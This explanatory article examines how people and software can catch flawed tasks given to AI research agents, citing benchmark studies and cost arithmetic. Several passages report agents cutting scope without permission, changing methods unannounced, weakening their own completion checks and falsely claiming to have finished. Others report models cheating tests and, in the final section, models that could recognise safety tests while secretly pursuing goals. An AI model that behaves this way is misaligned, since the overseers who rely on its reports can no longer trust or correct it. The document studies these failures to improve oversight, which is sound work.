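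This success is consistent with the argument against voting, which concerned agents that all receive the same flawed request. Here, the agents had enough sound information to solve the problem, and the answer they agreed on conflicted with a separate calculation. The researcher learned where to look from this conflict, and which answer was right from the sensor readings.

Trashchenkov recommends suspecting a task whenever every agent fails it in the same way. While he was building the benchmark, this rule exposed several unclear task descriptions, unstated conventions and scoring rules that rejected valid answers. The agents succeeded after he corrected these flaws. But all three agents also failed an energy storage scheduling task in the same way, even though its specification was sound. The rule becomes less useful as tasks get harder, because agents then share more failures that aren't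 caused by the specification.

### Which checks would catch the earlier examples?

The table shows how these checks would probably work on three flawed requests: the cylinder request with a contradictory Reynolds number, the cylinder request with no speed, and the request to measure H₀ from supernovae alone. The table omits proof checkers because they would need a formal version of each request.

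| Check | Contradictory cylinder request | Cylinder request with no speed | Supernova request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the finished report | Works if the reviewer recalculates the Reynolds number | Likely to fail, because the report gives a speed and nothing marks it as a guess | Likely to fail, because the fit is good and the value is plausible |
| Reading the logs and code | Shows whether the agent changed the speed | Can show that the agent chose the speed | Shows which file the agent used, but not the H₀ assumed in it |
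| Comparing the request with the input files | Works if the checker calculates the Reynolds number from the inputs | Finds a speed that is not in the request | Finds no conflict, because both treat H₀ as free |
| Comparing several agents' results | Works if the agents repair the request differently | Works if they choose different speeds | Fails, because they all get about 70 |
| Trying to break the result | Works if the critic tests whether the inputs agree | Works if the critic varies the speed | Works if the critic varies the assumed brightness |

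A program can look for the conflict or unexplained number that the cylinder requests leave. The supernova request, its code and its result all agree, so a program has no such sign to find. A critic can catch that flaw only by knowing, or at least suspecting, that the distances depend on an assumed brightness.

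## Where should people check, and what do their checks catch?

People should check just before a step that is expensive or impossible to undo, and they should read the whole specification, including the parts agents added. It is less clear how many flaws they would catch. In the closest test so far, researchers who were new to a project chose a corrected plan over an agent's original plan 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

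### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the probability that a specification has a flaw, h the share of flaws that a reviewer catches, C the cost that catching a flaw avoids, and k the cost of the check. On average, the check pays for itself if

p × h × C > k

Suppose 5% of specifications are flawed, a reviewer catches 60% of the flaws, and the next step is a $20,000 experiment. Each check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $600 and might cost $150 in expert time. If the next step is a $20 simulation, the same check saves an average of 60 cents. At these rates, a $150 check breaks even when a flaw would waste $5,000.

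The rates are only illustrative, but the result for the experiment doesn't depend on their exact values. If 5% of specifications are flawed, the check is worthwhile as long as the reviewer catches more than 15% of the flaws.

C includes the cost of everything that relies on the result. If a $20 simulation picks the compound for a $20,000 experiment, a flaw in the simulation can waste the $20,000, so the best place for a check is between the simulation and the experiment. Similarly, if a thousand $20 simulations use the same template, a flaw in the template wastes $20,000, so an expert should read the template once before any of them run.

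If each of the thousand simulations has its own specification, reading them all would cost $150,000 to protect $20,000 of computing. Reading a small sample can still show whether there is a problem with how the agents write specifications. If an expert reads 20 and finds flaws in three, the estimated flaw rate is 15% divided by the 60% catch rate, or 25%. The team would then do better to correct the agents' instructions than to keep reading specifications.

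A check at the start can miss flaws that agents add later while filling in the details. Suppose agents spend $1,000 on design and trial simulations before a $20,000 experiment, and a check catches 60% of flawed specifications. If 5% of users' requests are flawed, checking them at the start saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $21,000 = $630. If the agents' additions raise the flawed share to 8%, checking just before the experiment saves 0.08 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $960. Asking the user about an obvious gap at the start is still worthwhile because it costs almost nothing.

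Each additional reviewer saves less than the one before. After one reviewer has caught 60% of the flaws, 2% of the original specifications still have an undetected flaw. A second reviewer with the same catch rate saves another $240 per experiment, and a third saves $96, which is less than the $150 cost of a review. These figures assume that reviewers miss flaws independently. Two reviewers from the same laboratory may miss the same flaws, and the second would then save less.

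### Are early checks a hundred times cheaper?

There is only poor evidence for the figure software engineers often cite, that a mistake in a program's requirements costs 100 times as much to fix after release as at the start. If the figure were right, it would be a strong reason to check specifications early, because requirements are the software equivalent of a specification.

Many articles that say bugs are 100 times more expensive to fix in production rely on a chart attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Slashdot's *Everyone Cites That 'Bugs Are 100x More Expensive To Fix in Production'* reports that the software consultant Hillel Wayne concluded that the study behind the chart doesn't exist. Other articles rely on a curve that the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, using data from IBM and three other companies. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix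 a Software Defect?* (2013), the author Laurent Bossavit found that Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that problems developers fixed in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than those they fixed soon after introducing them. Earlier reports had varied widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of late to early effort of 137 and 117 for large projects, but without giving the underlying data. At a NASA centre, some non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

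All 171 projects used the same development method, created by the employer of two of the researchers, so the result may not apply to less disciplined teams. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of fixing a problem, not the harm the faulty software did in the meantime. They suggest that late fixes take less effort now than in the 1970s, when programmers used punched cards, because modern tools make code easier to change.

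Simulations are similar to modern software in this respect. Rerunning the cylinder simulation at the right speed costs $20 whether the user notices the mistake that day or a month later, but repeating a flawed experiment may require new samples. The savings from an early check therefore depend on what the next step uses up, so a team should estimate that cost instead of applying a general ratio.

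Even an error that is easy to fix can waste a lot of work if it is found late. By the time someone corrects the cylinder's speed, an engineer may have designed a support around the first result.

### What people caught in four research attempts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from hypothesis to finished paper using a pipeline of six agents. A separate coding agent ran the experiments. The researchers wanted as little human involvement as possible, but people still reviewed ideas, stopped failing experiments and toned down claims. Three attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

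Before running the three attempts that failed, Trehan and Chopra sent the ideas to researchers whose papers had inspired them. These experts found real problems. In one case, the agent had misread their paper's suggestions for future work. Another idea combined two methods for planning in uncertain environments, and the experts warned that it would be difficult to build and need a lot of computing.

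Both attempts went ahead anyway, and the agents never addressed the warning about computing in their plans for the second. Training for the second attempt completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, and the coding agent then replaced the planned method with a simpler one. The test was also too easy to show which method was better, because the new method and the one it was supposed to beat both avoided almost every failure.

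The third failed attempt shows the limits of an early check. It aimed to improve Dreamer, a system that learns by acting in a simulated world and collecting new data as it goes. After the experts had commented on the idea, agents planned an experiment that trained Dreamer on a fixed set of recordings of random actions. This broke a basic assumption of the method, but the flaw became apparent only when the pipeline evaluated the results. The experts couldn't have caught it because they had seen only the idea, but someone who knew Dreamer could probably have caught it by reading the finished plan.

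In the attempt that succeeded, meaningless output got through the pipeline until a person stepped in. The first draft of the paper still played down the problems, and people had to make sure the paper reported them. Trehan and Chopra described such failures without counting them, so their study doesn't show what share of them people or agents caught.

### How often do reviewers recognise a flawed plan?

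Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, come closest to measuring a human catch rate. Over about six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 computational projects, reviewing them several times a day and correcting their plans. The team turned 248 of these corrections into a test. Each case provides the project's files from before the correction and a choice between the agent's original plan and the corrected one.

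One project simulated cloth with a model that had six adjustable parameters. The agent had set four of them to zero in every earlier run, although no measurement supported this. When the best values for the other two parameters reached the edge of the search range, the agent planned a finer search over the same two. The senior researcher told it to fit all six. In another project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding tasks, and the agent planned to try a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one, and an audit later found that the scoring program had failed to extract the model's answers.

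Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who had not worked on the projects took the test with an AI assistant available. They chose the corrected plan in 73.4% of cases. The best of five AI models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 63.5% at its best setting. At medium reasoning effort, the other four chose the original plan more often than the corrected one. Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied, which removed some that every model found easy. The gap between people and models may therefore be smaller on ordinary decisions.

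A score of 73.4% does not mean that people would catch 73.4% of flaws, because some correct choices are lucky guesses. If a reviewer recognises the better plan in a share h of cases and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

h + (1 − h)/2

Setting this equal to 0.734 gives h = 0.47. At that catch rate, a check before the $20,000 experiment saves about $470 on average, still well above its $150 cost.

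The rate could be lower in practice, because a reviewer in a pipeline usually sees one plan, with no correction beside it to suggest what might be wrong. But someone who knows the project might do better than a newcomer. The senior researchers caught the problem in every case because the test consists of their corrections, but nobody counted the problems they missed. Many of the corrections were about which experiment to run next, so the test is only partly about ill-posed problems.

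Project notes can mislead a reviewer. All five models scored lower with the project files than with only the two plans, and their average fell from 55.8% to 39.2%. In the coding case, the notes included an unverified claim that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. Claude Opus 5 accepted the claim and chose the larger model. The people always had the files, so the study doesn't show whether the notes misled them too.

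People may also accept a plan with too little checking because it comes from a machine. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it in pilots and doctors, among others. A reviewer who has approved forty sound specifications in a row may only glance at the next one. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Trehan and Chopra measured how much this lowers the catch rate when scientists review an agent's plans.

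A laboratory could measure its catch rate by occasionally planting a flaw in a specification and removing it before any work begins. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted flaws, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. That interval is wide, but all of it is above the 15% catch rate needed to justify a check before the $20,000 experiment. Reviewers who know that some flaws are planted may also pay more attention.

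### What scientists want to check

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, describes interviews with 17 scientists about what would make an agent trustworthy. Several said they compared AI answers with the original publications instead of relying on summaries. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 adds that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened.

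Most of these checks would catch errors in individual steps rather than flaws in the task. The worry about one-sided searches is closer to a worry about the task itself, because it concerns an assumption that the scientist brought to the task.

The interviews covered what scientists want and say they do, so they don't measure how often checks catch problems. All the interviewees were in the United States. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) notes that they drew no single boundary for acceptable use, which fits the checkpoint rule that the right amount of checking depends on the task.

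*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, and a follow-up doesn't show that they found a mistake.

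Time for checking is becoming scarce. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output.

### Most flags can be false alarms

An automated flagger can reduce the reading by picking out specifications for a person to check. But if few specifications are flawed, most of its flags may be wrong. Let s be the share of flawed specifications that it flags and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are real is

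ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

If 50 of 1,000 tasks are flawed, a flagger that catches 80% of flaws and has a 10% false-alarm rate raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the catch rate held at 80%.

| Flawed tasks | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 tasks | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 135 | 30% |
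| 5% | 2% | 59 | 68% |
| 1% | 10% | 107 | 7% |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are real much more than catching extra flaws does. If 5% of tasks are flawed and the false-alarm rate is 10%, only 34% of flags would be real even if the flagger caught every flaw. Real flaggers can do much worse. At the same 5% rate, only about one in eight flags from Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer would be real, even when the reviewer has access to logs and code.

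A flagger can save reviewers a lot of work even if only 30% of its flags are correct. If each specification takes ten minutes to read, reading 135 flagged ones takes about 22 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But after many false alarms, reviewers may start to dismiss flags without reading the specifications. If they dismissed half of the flags at random, the share of flaws that reached a person would fall from 80% to 40%.

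The flags also change which checks are worth paying for. A flagged task has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the reviewer catches 60% of flaws, a $150 check on a flagged task is worth paying for when a flaw would waste more than about $840. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged tasks are flawed, or 1.2%, so the threshold for checking one of them is about $22,000. Checking an unflagged task before the $20,000 experiment would save about $139 on average, slightly less than the check costs.

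This calculation assumes that people are as good at catching the flaws the flagger missed as the ones it flagged. If the missed flaws are harder to see, checking unflagged tasks is worth even less. But a laboratory that never checks unflagged tasks can't find out how many flaws its flagger misses, so the laboratory should still check a small random sample of them.

### Stage gates and questions between agents

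Some research systems already stop and wait for a person. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system of the same name with four stages, from choosing a target protein to refining candidate molecules. The system pauses at certain decision points, where an expert can approve the result, reject it, correct a parameter or go back to an earlier state. In a run on Parkinson's disease, the expert overrode the software's prediction of where a drug would bind to the protein and used a known molecule to mark the site instead. Mozi then screened 377,760 compounds against that site.

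The whole run took about 35 minutes, so an undetected mistake would have wasted little computing. A gate is more useful just before chemists make the selected compounds, and Mozi can pause there too. Cao and colleagues tested the system on 88 tasks and described three full runs, but they did not compare runs with and without the gates, so their results don't show how many flaws the gates catch.

Other systems are designed to clear up problems without a person. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question first. They based it on errors in 824 logs, sorting the errors into four types.

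| Type of error | Share | Example from the cylinder simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted information | 36.8% | An agent converts the speed to the wrong unit |
| Missing information | 29.1% | An agent passes on the drag but leaves out the speed |
| Unclear reference | 27.3% | Two agents use "the baseline" for different simulations |
| Task beyond the agent's ability | 6.8% | A writing agent has to choose the solver |

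AgentAsk first learned when to ask questions by imitating a stronger model. Further training rewarded questions that resolved the issue and penalised asking often. AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to the cost and running time.

AgentAsk puts its questions to other agents, which limits what it can do about an ill-posed problem. It could recover a caveat that one agent left out of its message, such as the reason for lowering the water's speed. But if the user never gave a speed, the other agents can only guess, so the question has to go to the user.

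Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, recommend asking such questions in one session before the agent starts a long run. The user and agent agree on goals and limits, and the agent then works alone within them. It still needs approval for actions that could be harmful or irreversible, and the limits are stricter where the risk is greater. The researchers warn that agents often stop too early or too often, which wastes the user's time, as false alarms do. They describe six useful applications of this approach but have not yet measured its effect on errors.

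### A list of assumptions

A reviewer can work faster if the agent lists what it has assumed. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of agents that help scientists analyse complex data, the agent showed users a checklist of steps before it started, so they could inspect and adjust the plan. However, a list of steps can leave out the most important choice. In the cylinder task, for example, the step "Simulate the flow" would be the same at any speed, so a reviewer couldn't tell from it which speed the agent had chosen.

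Reed and colleagues recommend that agents record their inputs and assumptions in a standard format. For the cylinder request with no speed, the record could look like this:

| Input | Value | Source | Would another reasonable value change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 1 cm | User's request | No need to ask, because the user chose it |
| Viscosity | 10⁻⁶ m²/s | Standard value for water at 20 °C | Only slightly, near room temperature |
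| Speed | 1 cm/s | Agent's choice | Yes: below about 4.7 mm/s, the cylinder sheds no vortices |

A reviewer could go straight to the last row. Software could also stop the run whenever the source is "agent's choice" and the last column is "yes". This would avoid most pointless interruptions if the agent judges correctly which choices matter.

The sources column would also have helped with the cloth simulation. An accurate entry for the four parameters fixed at zero would have been "same as earlier runs", which would have prompted a reviewer to ask where those values originally came from. But an agent can only list assumptions it has identified. In the supernova task, it would probably have listed H₀ as a free parameter without mentioning the value that the makers of the data had assumed.

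### Blocking a report with a known fatal flaw

A pipeline could also follow Fei and colleagues' untested suggestion to refuse a report if the agent judges the result invalid in its own review. The agent would then have to fix the problem, withdraw the claim or ask a person to decide.

The rule could create a lot of work for people, since it might have blocked 82.5% of the reports in Fei and colleagues' test. Sending each blocked report to an expert at $150 would cost an average of about $124 per run. It would be cheaper to return each blocked report to the agent first and involve a person only if the agent can't fix the flaw or disputes that it is fatal.

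The rule also gives agents a reason to leave flaws out of their reviews. If developers trained agents to get as many reports released as possible, the agents could learn to describe a fatal flaw as a minor limitation. To prevent this, developers could reward agents for flagging real flaws and have people read a random sample of the reports that pass.

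## How much research can be delegated to AI on this evidence?

People can delegate many well-posed problems whose answers are easy to check. The evidence doesn't yet support delegating the choice of question, because agents that write working code and design good experiments still often accept a flawed plan. Some scholars would delegate less on principle. However, agents' judgment shows signs of improving so fast that this limit may not last.

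### Delegate the answers and keep the questions

Agents have become very good at problems that someone has already stated properly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is hard to guess but easy to check. One is to find the width of the disturbances that develop in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. A leading specialist could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer.

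With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without search, both solved 46. Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so a difference of a few problems means little.

Agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in random grids. Mathematicians had stated both problems long before, and both solutions came with formal proofs that a program could check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, as Erdős problem 124 showed.

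A well-defined calculation comes late in research. Physicists first construct a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues therefore say that success on their problems does not show that AI can do research independently. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on uninteresting details and are poor at switching to a simpler related problem when the original is too hard. They say they can't quantify these impressions.

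Their test also shows how hard it is to write a well-posed problem. After the final runs, they found that two of the 50 prompts did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading had to allow for different choices. Experts had written these problems to have one checkable answer, so everyday requests to agents probably have more gaps. Agents can also reject well-posed problems. Without web search, Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

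AI companies seem to divide the work in a similar way. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an assessment in which the evaluation group METR saw no sign that four leading companies let agents decide what to study or how to spend money. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) likewise argues that people should define the problem, decide which trade-offs are acceptable and test what the agents produce.

Fujimura let an agent choose its own research questions but told it to revise or discard any whose main result would follow from definitions or from how the data were produced. Nothing enforced this rule, and two of the five finished studies, on Swiss crops and weather forecasts, still had problems of this kind.

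A person also influenced those questions more than it might seem. In one development run, Fujimura stopped restricting the agent to computer science and added a one-sentence hint about societal problems. Candidate questions on such problems rose from 0 of 15 to 14 of 15. Other instructions changed too, so the hint may not explain the whole shift.

### Do without full autonomy

Hosseini (2026) argues in *Does science need autonomous AI?* that science doesn't need systems that design and carry out their own research. In his view, claims that they save money often leave out the costs of development, environmental damage, human oversight and repeating faulty work. He also worries that scientists who can't see how a system reached its conclusion will tend to report the outcome without the uncertainties and open questions.

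He would have people do the science and AI verify and strengthen it, reversing the usual arrangement in which AI does the work and people check it. He calls this "AI in the loop". The physics test offers some support for this. On several problems where Astra seemed to be wrong, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. The tool BenchGuard also found benchmark defects that human reviewers had missed.

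Responsibility is another reason to limit autonomy. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them therefore have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents did, and answer for the research when others question it.

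Unreported repairs make all three duties harder to fulfill. If an agent lowers the water's speed in the cylinder simulation without saying so, the scientist who signs the paper can't disclose the change but is still accountable for the drag figure.

Pennock's argument allows a lot of delegation, but only as much as someone can oversee. That could be a tight limit, given the months Gusev and Bernal Neira expect to spend reviewing their agents' output.

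### Expect judgment to catch up

Agents' judgment may be improving fast enough to make these limits temporary. The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It measures the last two abilities on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

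The model under test planned the experiments, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and computing budget.

The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

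compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was demanding for the model, because the human figure came from the best expert attempt on each task, while the model's figure averaged all its attempts. But the experts could not use AI to help design experiments.

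The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year. But the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mostly by reaching good results sooner.

These figures also weaken Hosseini's argument about cost, at least for this kind of work. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The difference would pay for almost 60 expert checks at $150 each. This comparison leaves out the cost of developing the model and any environmental damage.

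### Does choosing good experiments show an ability to reject a bad task?

TasteVal doesn't directly show how much research can be delegated to AI, because it contained no flawed tasks. The researchers reviewed each specification, ran trial agents on it and had a person attempt it, then revised or dropped tasks that failed these checks. A model that accepts every task could therefore score as well as one that would question a flawed task.

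A model can also be good at one of the two abilities and poor at the other. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human attempts, but in Yang and Wang's mechanics test it rejected few of the impossible problems until the answer form offered the option "flawed". Opus 5.5 did well on both tests, so the abilities may be improving together, but two models are too few to show that one leads to the other.

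Jaffe and Sherburn did test one kind of incomplete task, using versions of four tasks in which they withheld the scoring method and told the model only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, although with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The models nearly always built their own measure of progress, and Opus 5 often based it on public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. That is a sensible way to handle missing information the model has been told about, but it doesn't show whether the models would have noticed a gap that nobody mentioned.

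In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models could reject a flawed plan. They extracted 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They classed each plan as weak or sound using the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve models judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The researchers also tried a second, stricter prompt, with instructions to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

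| Model | Standard prompt: weak plans rejected | Standard prompt: sound plans rejected | Strict prompt: weak plans rejected | Strict prompt: sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 25.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 2.8% | 72.2% | 33.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 8.2% | 80.1% | 63.8% |

With the standard prompt, the average model approved 74% of the weak plans. The strict prompt mostly made models reject more plans, both weak and sound. The gap between the average rejection rates for weak and sound plans was about 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the average model was no better at telling them apart. Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its gap grew from 25 to 39 points.

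The conference's reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have marked some plans down for faults that weren't visible in the plans alone. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. All 12 models predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

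Kanke's study included both of those newer models and tested whether agents can choose among their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them before any had run. Separate agents then attempted every experiment. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but fewer than half of those extended the original paper in a non-obvious way.

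The agents' top choices were better than random picks, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first experiment the agent had written down. An agent may therefore be a good source of ideas but not much help in deciding which to pursue. However, AI judges decided which experiments were valuable.

### What agents do with open-ended research

Whole research projects require both kinds of judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about building a detector that warns when the kind of data a model receives has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded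 its work as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering, and the researchers had to step in only for logistics, such as a bug in the harness. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then abandoned those hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

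The agent ruled out six approaches to the detector question within 14 hours and later wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It dismissed a sound question on weak evidence, which would be as harmful in a pipeline as accepting a bad one. The setup may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to abstain.

The agents were also warned repeatedly by an AI reviewer that they could consult. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. Kirgis and colleagues relate this to the known tendency of language models to accept the premise of a request without questioning it. It also resembles the runs in AutoResearchEval where an agent found a severe flaw and delivered its conclusion anyway.

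Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, so running out of resources doesn't explain these failures. Another run on the detector question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, had similar problems.

The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But the results did not simply confirm the team's expectations, since nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted before the experiments that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

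In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the questions came instead from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. They proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and specified what each had to achieve to succeed. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit. They received the success criteria in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data.

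None of the 135 submissions met every condition. In 114 of them, the paper failed an integrity check, most often because it did not match its code or its numbers contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity checks on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

The score of zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because one missing file was enough to fail a submission, and 128 submissions lacked some required file or record. Astra met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success on four of the 15 problems. Nobody had solved these problems before, so some of the targets may be impossible, and an agent that reported this would probably still have failed. There was also no human comparison, and Astra, which scored highest, graded the submissions.

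Lee and colleagues read the agents' working records from 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In 34 runs, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, an agent cut the scope of the task without permission.

Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built its completion check from the script's list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished, although four planned runs had never started.

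These results suggest that a well-framed task is not always safe to delegate. Scientists framed these tasks and stated the conditions for success, but the agents still often claimed more than they had done. The physics problems were safer to delegate because each had an answer that a program could check in seconds. Checking a follow-up paper takes expertise and time because the reader has to compare its claims with the code and logs.

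*NeuriCo*, which describes an open-source research system of the same name, reports similar strengths and weaknesses after 180 runs on more than 60 machine-learning ideas over 20 weeks. The agents were good at summarising literature, selecting data and statistical analysis, and they reported null results honestly, but they were consistently poor at judging the quality of research. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that their agents had misrepresented results to make them look better. The integrity checks used by Lee's team counted any mismatch between a paper and its code, whether or not it made the results look better, which may partly explain why so many submissions failed.

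### Delegating research on AI safety

The hardest case is research on whether AI systems are safe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains why delegating it is appealing. AI models now help develop their successors, so alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, may need similar help to keep up.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could make a dangerous system look safe even if none of the research agents were trying to deceive anyone. The agents would have to estimate how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Measuring this directly would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it did, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty.

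An agent can run such a test perfectly and still not answer the original question. The question is under-constrained because a trustworthy system might pass, but so might one that has learned to recognise tests. Agents may also introduce flaws that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the system that it was being tested.

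Combining many studies doesn't solve the problem if they share a flaw, as the supernova fits did. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all mislead is 20%.

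In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but here a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues also point to how current models handle impossible coding tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

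Other research suggests that agents can already do useful safety work when the problem is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and excessive flattery. Public tests for these faults already existed. The best methods reduced the faults significantly while largely preserving the models' other abilities.

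The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that research directions from people did not improve the agents' results. A monitor flagged possible cheating in 39 of 1,601 records of the agents' work, and none of the confirmed attempts became a reported method. But the paper acknowledges that agents have nothing to aim for without a test. Its results support delegating the search for a fix once people have chosen the measure, but they don't rule out that the measure itself is wrong.

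Agents also seem weak at deciding which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, plus or minus about 10 points, when guessing would give 50%. Researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

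The researchers also found these judgments hard. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgments they felt strongly about. The 77% figure applies to pairs with a clear difference in scores. Leaving the choice of safety research to one person would therefore be risky too, and discussion among several people seems to help.

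Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make more delegation safe. The first is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but it's difficult to confirm that it has carried over to work nobody can check. The second is to break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, but existing methods have no good way to recombine the smaller judgments when their errors are related.
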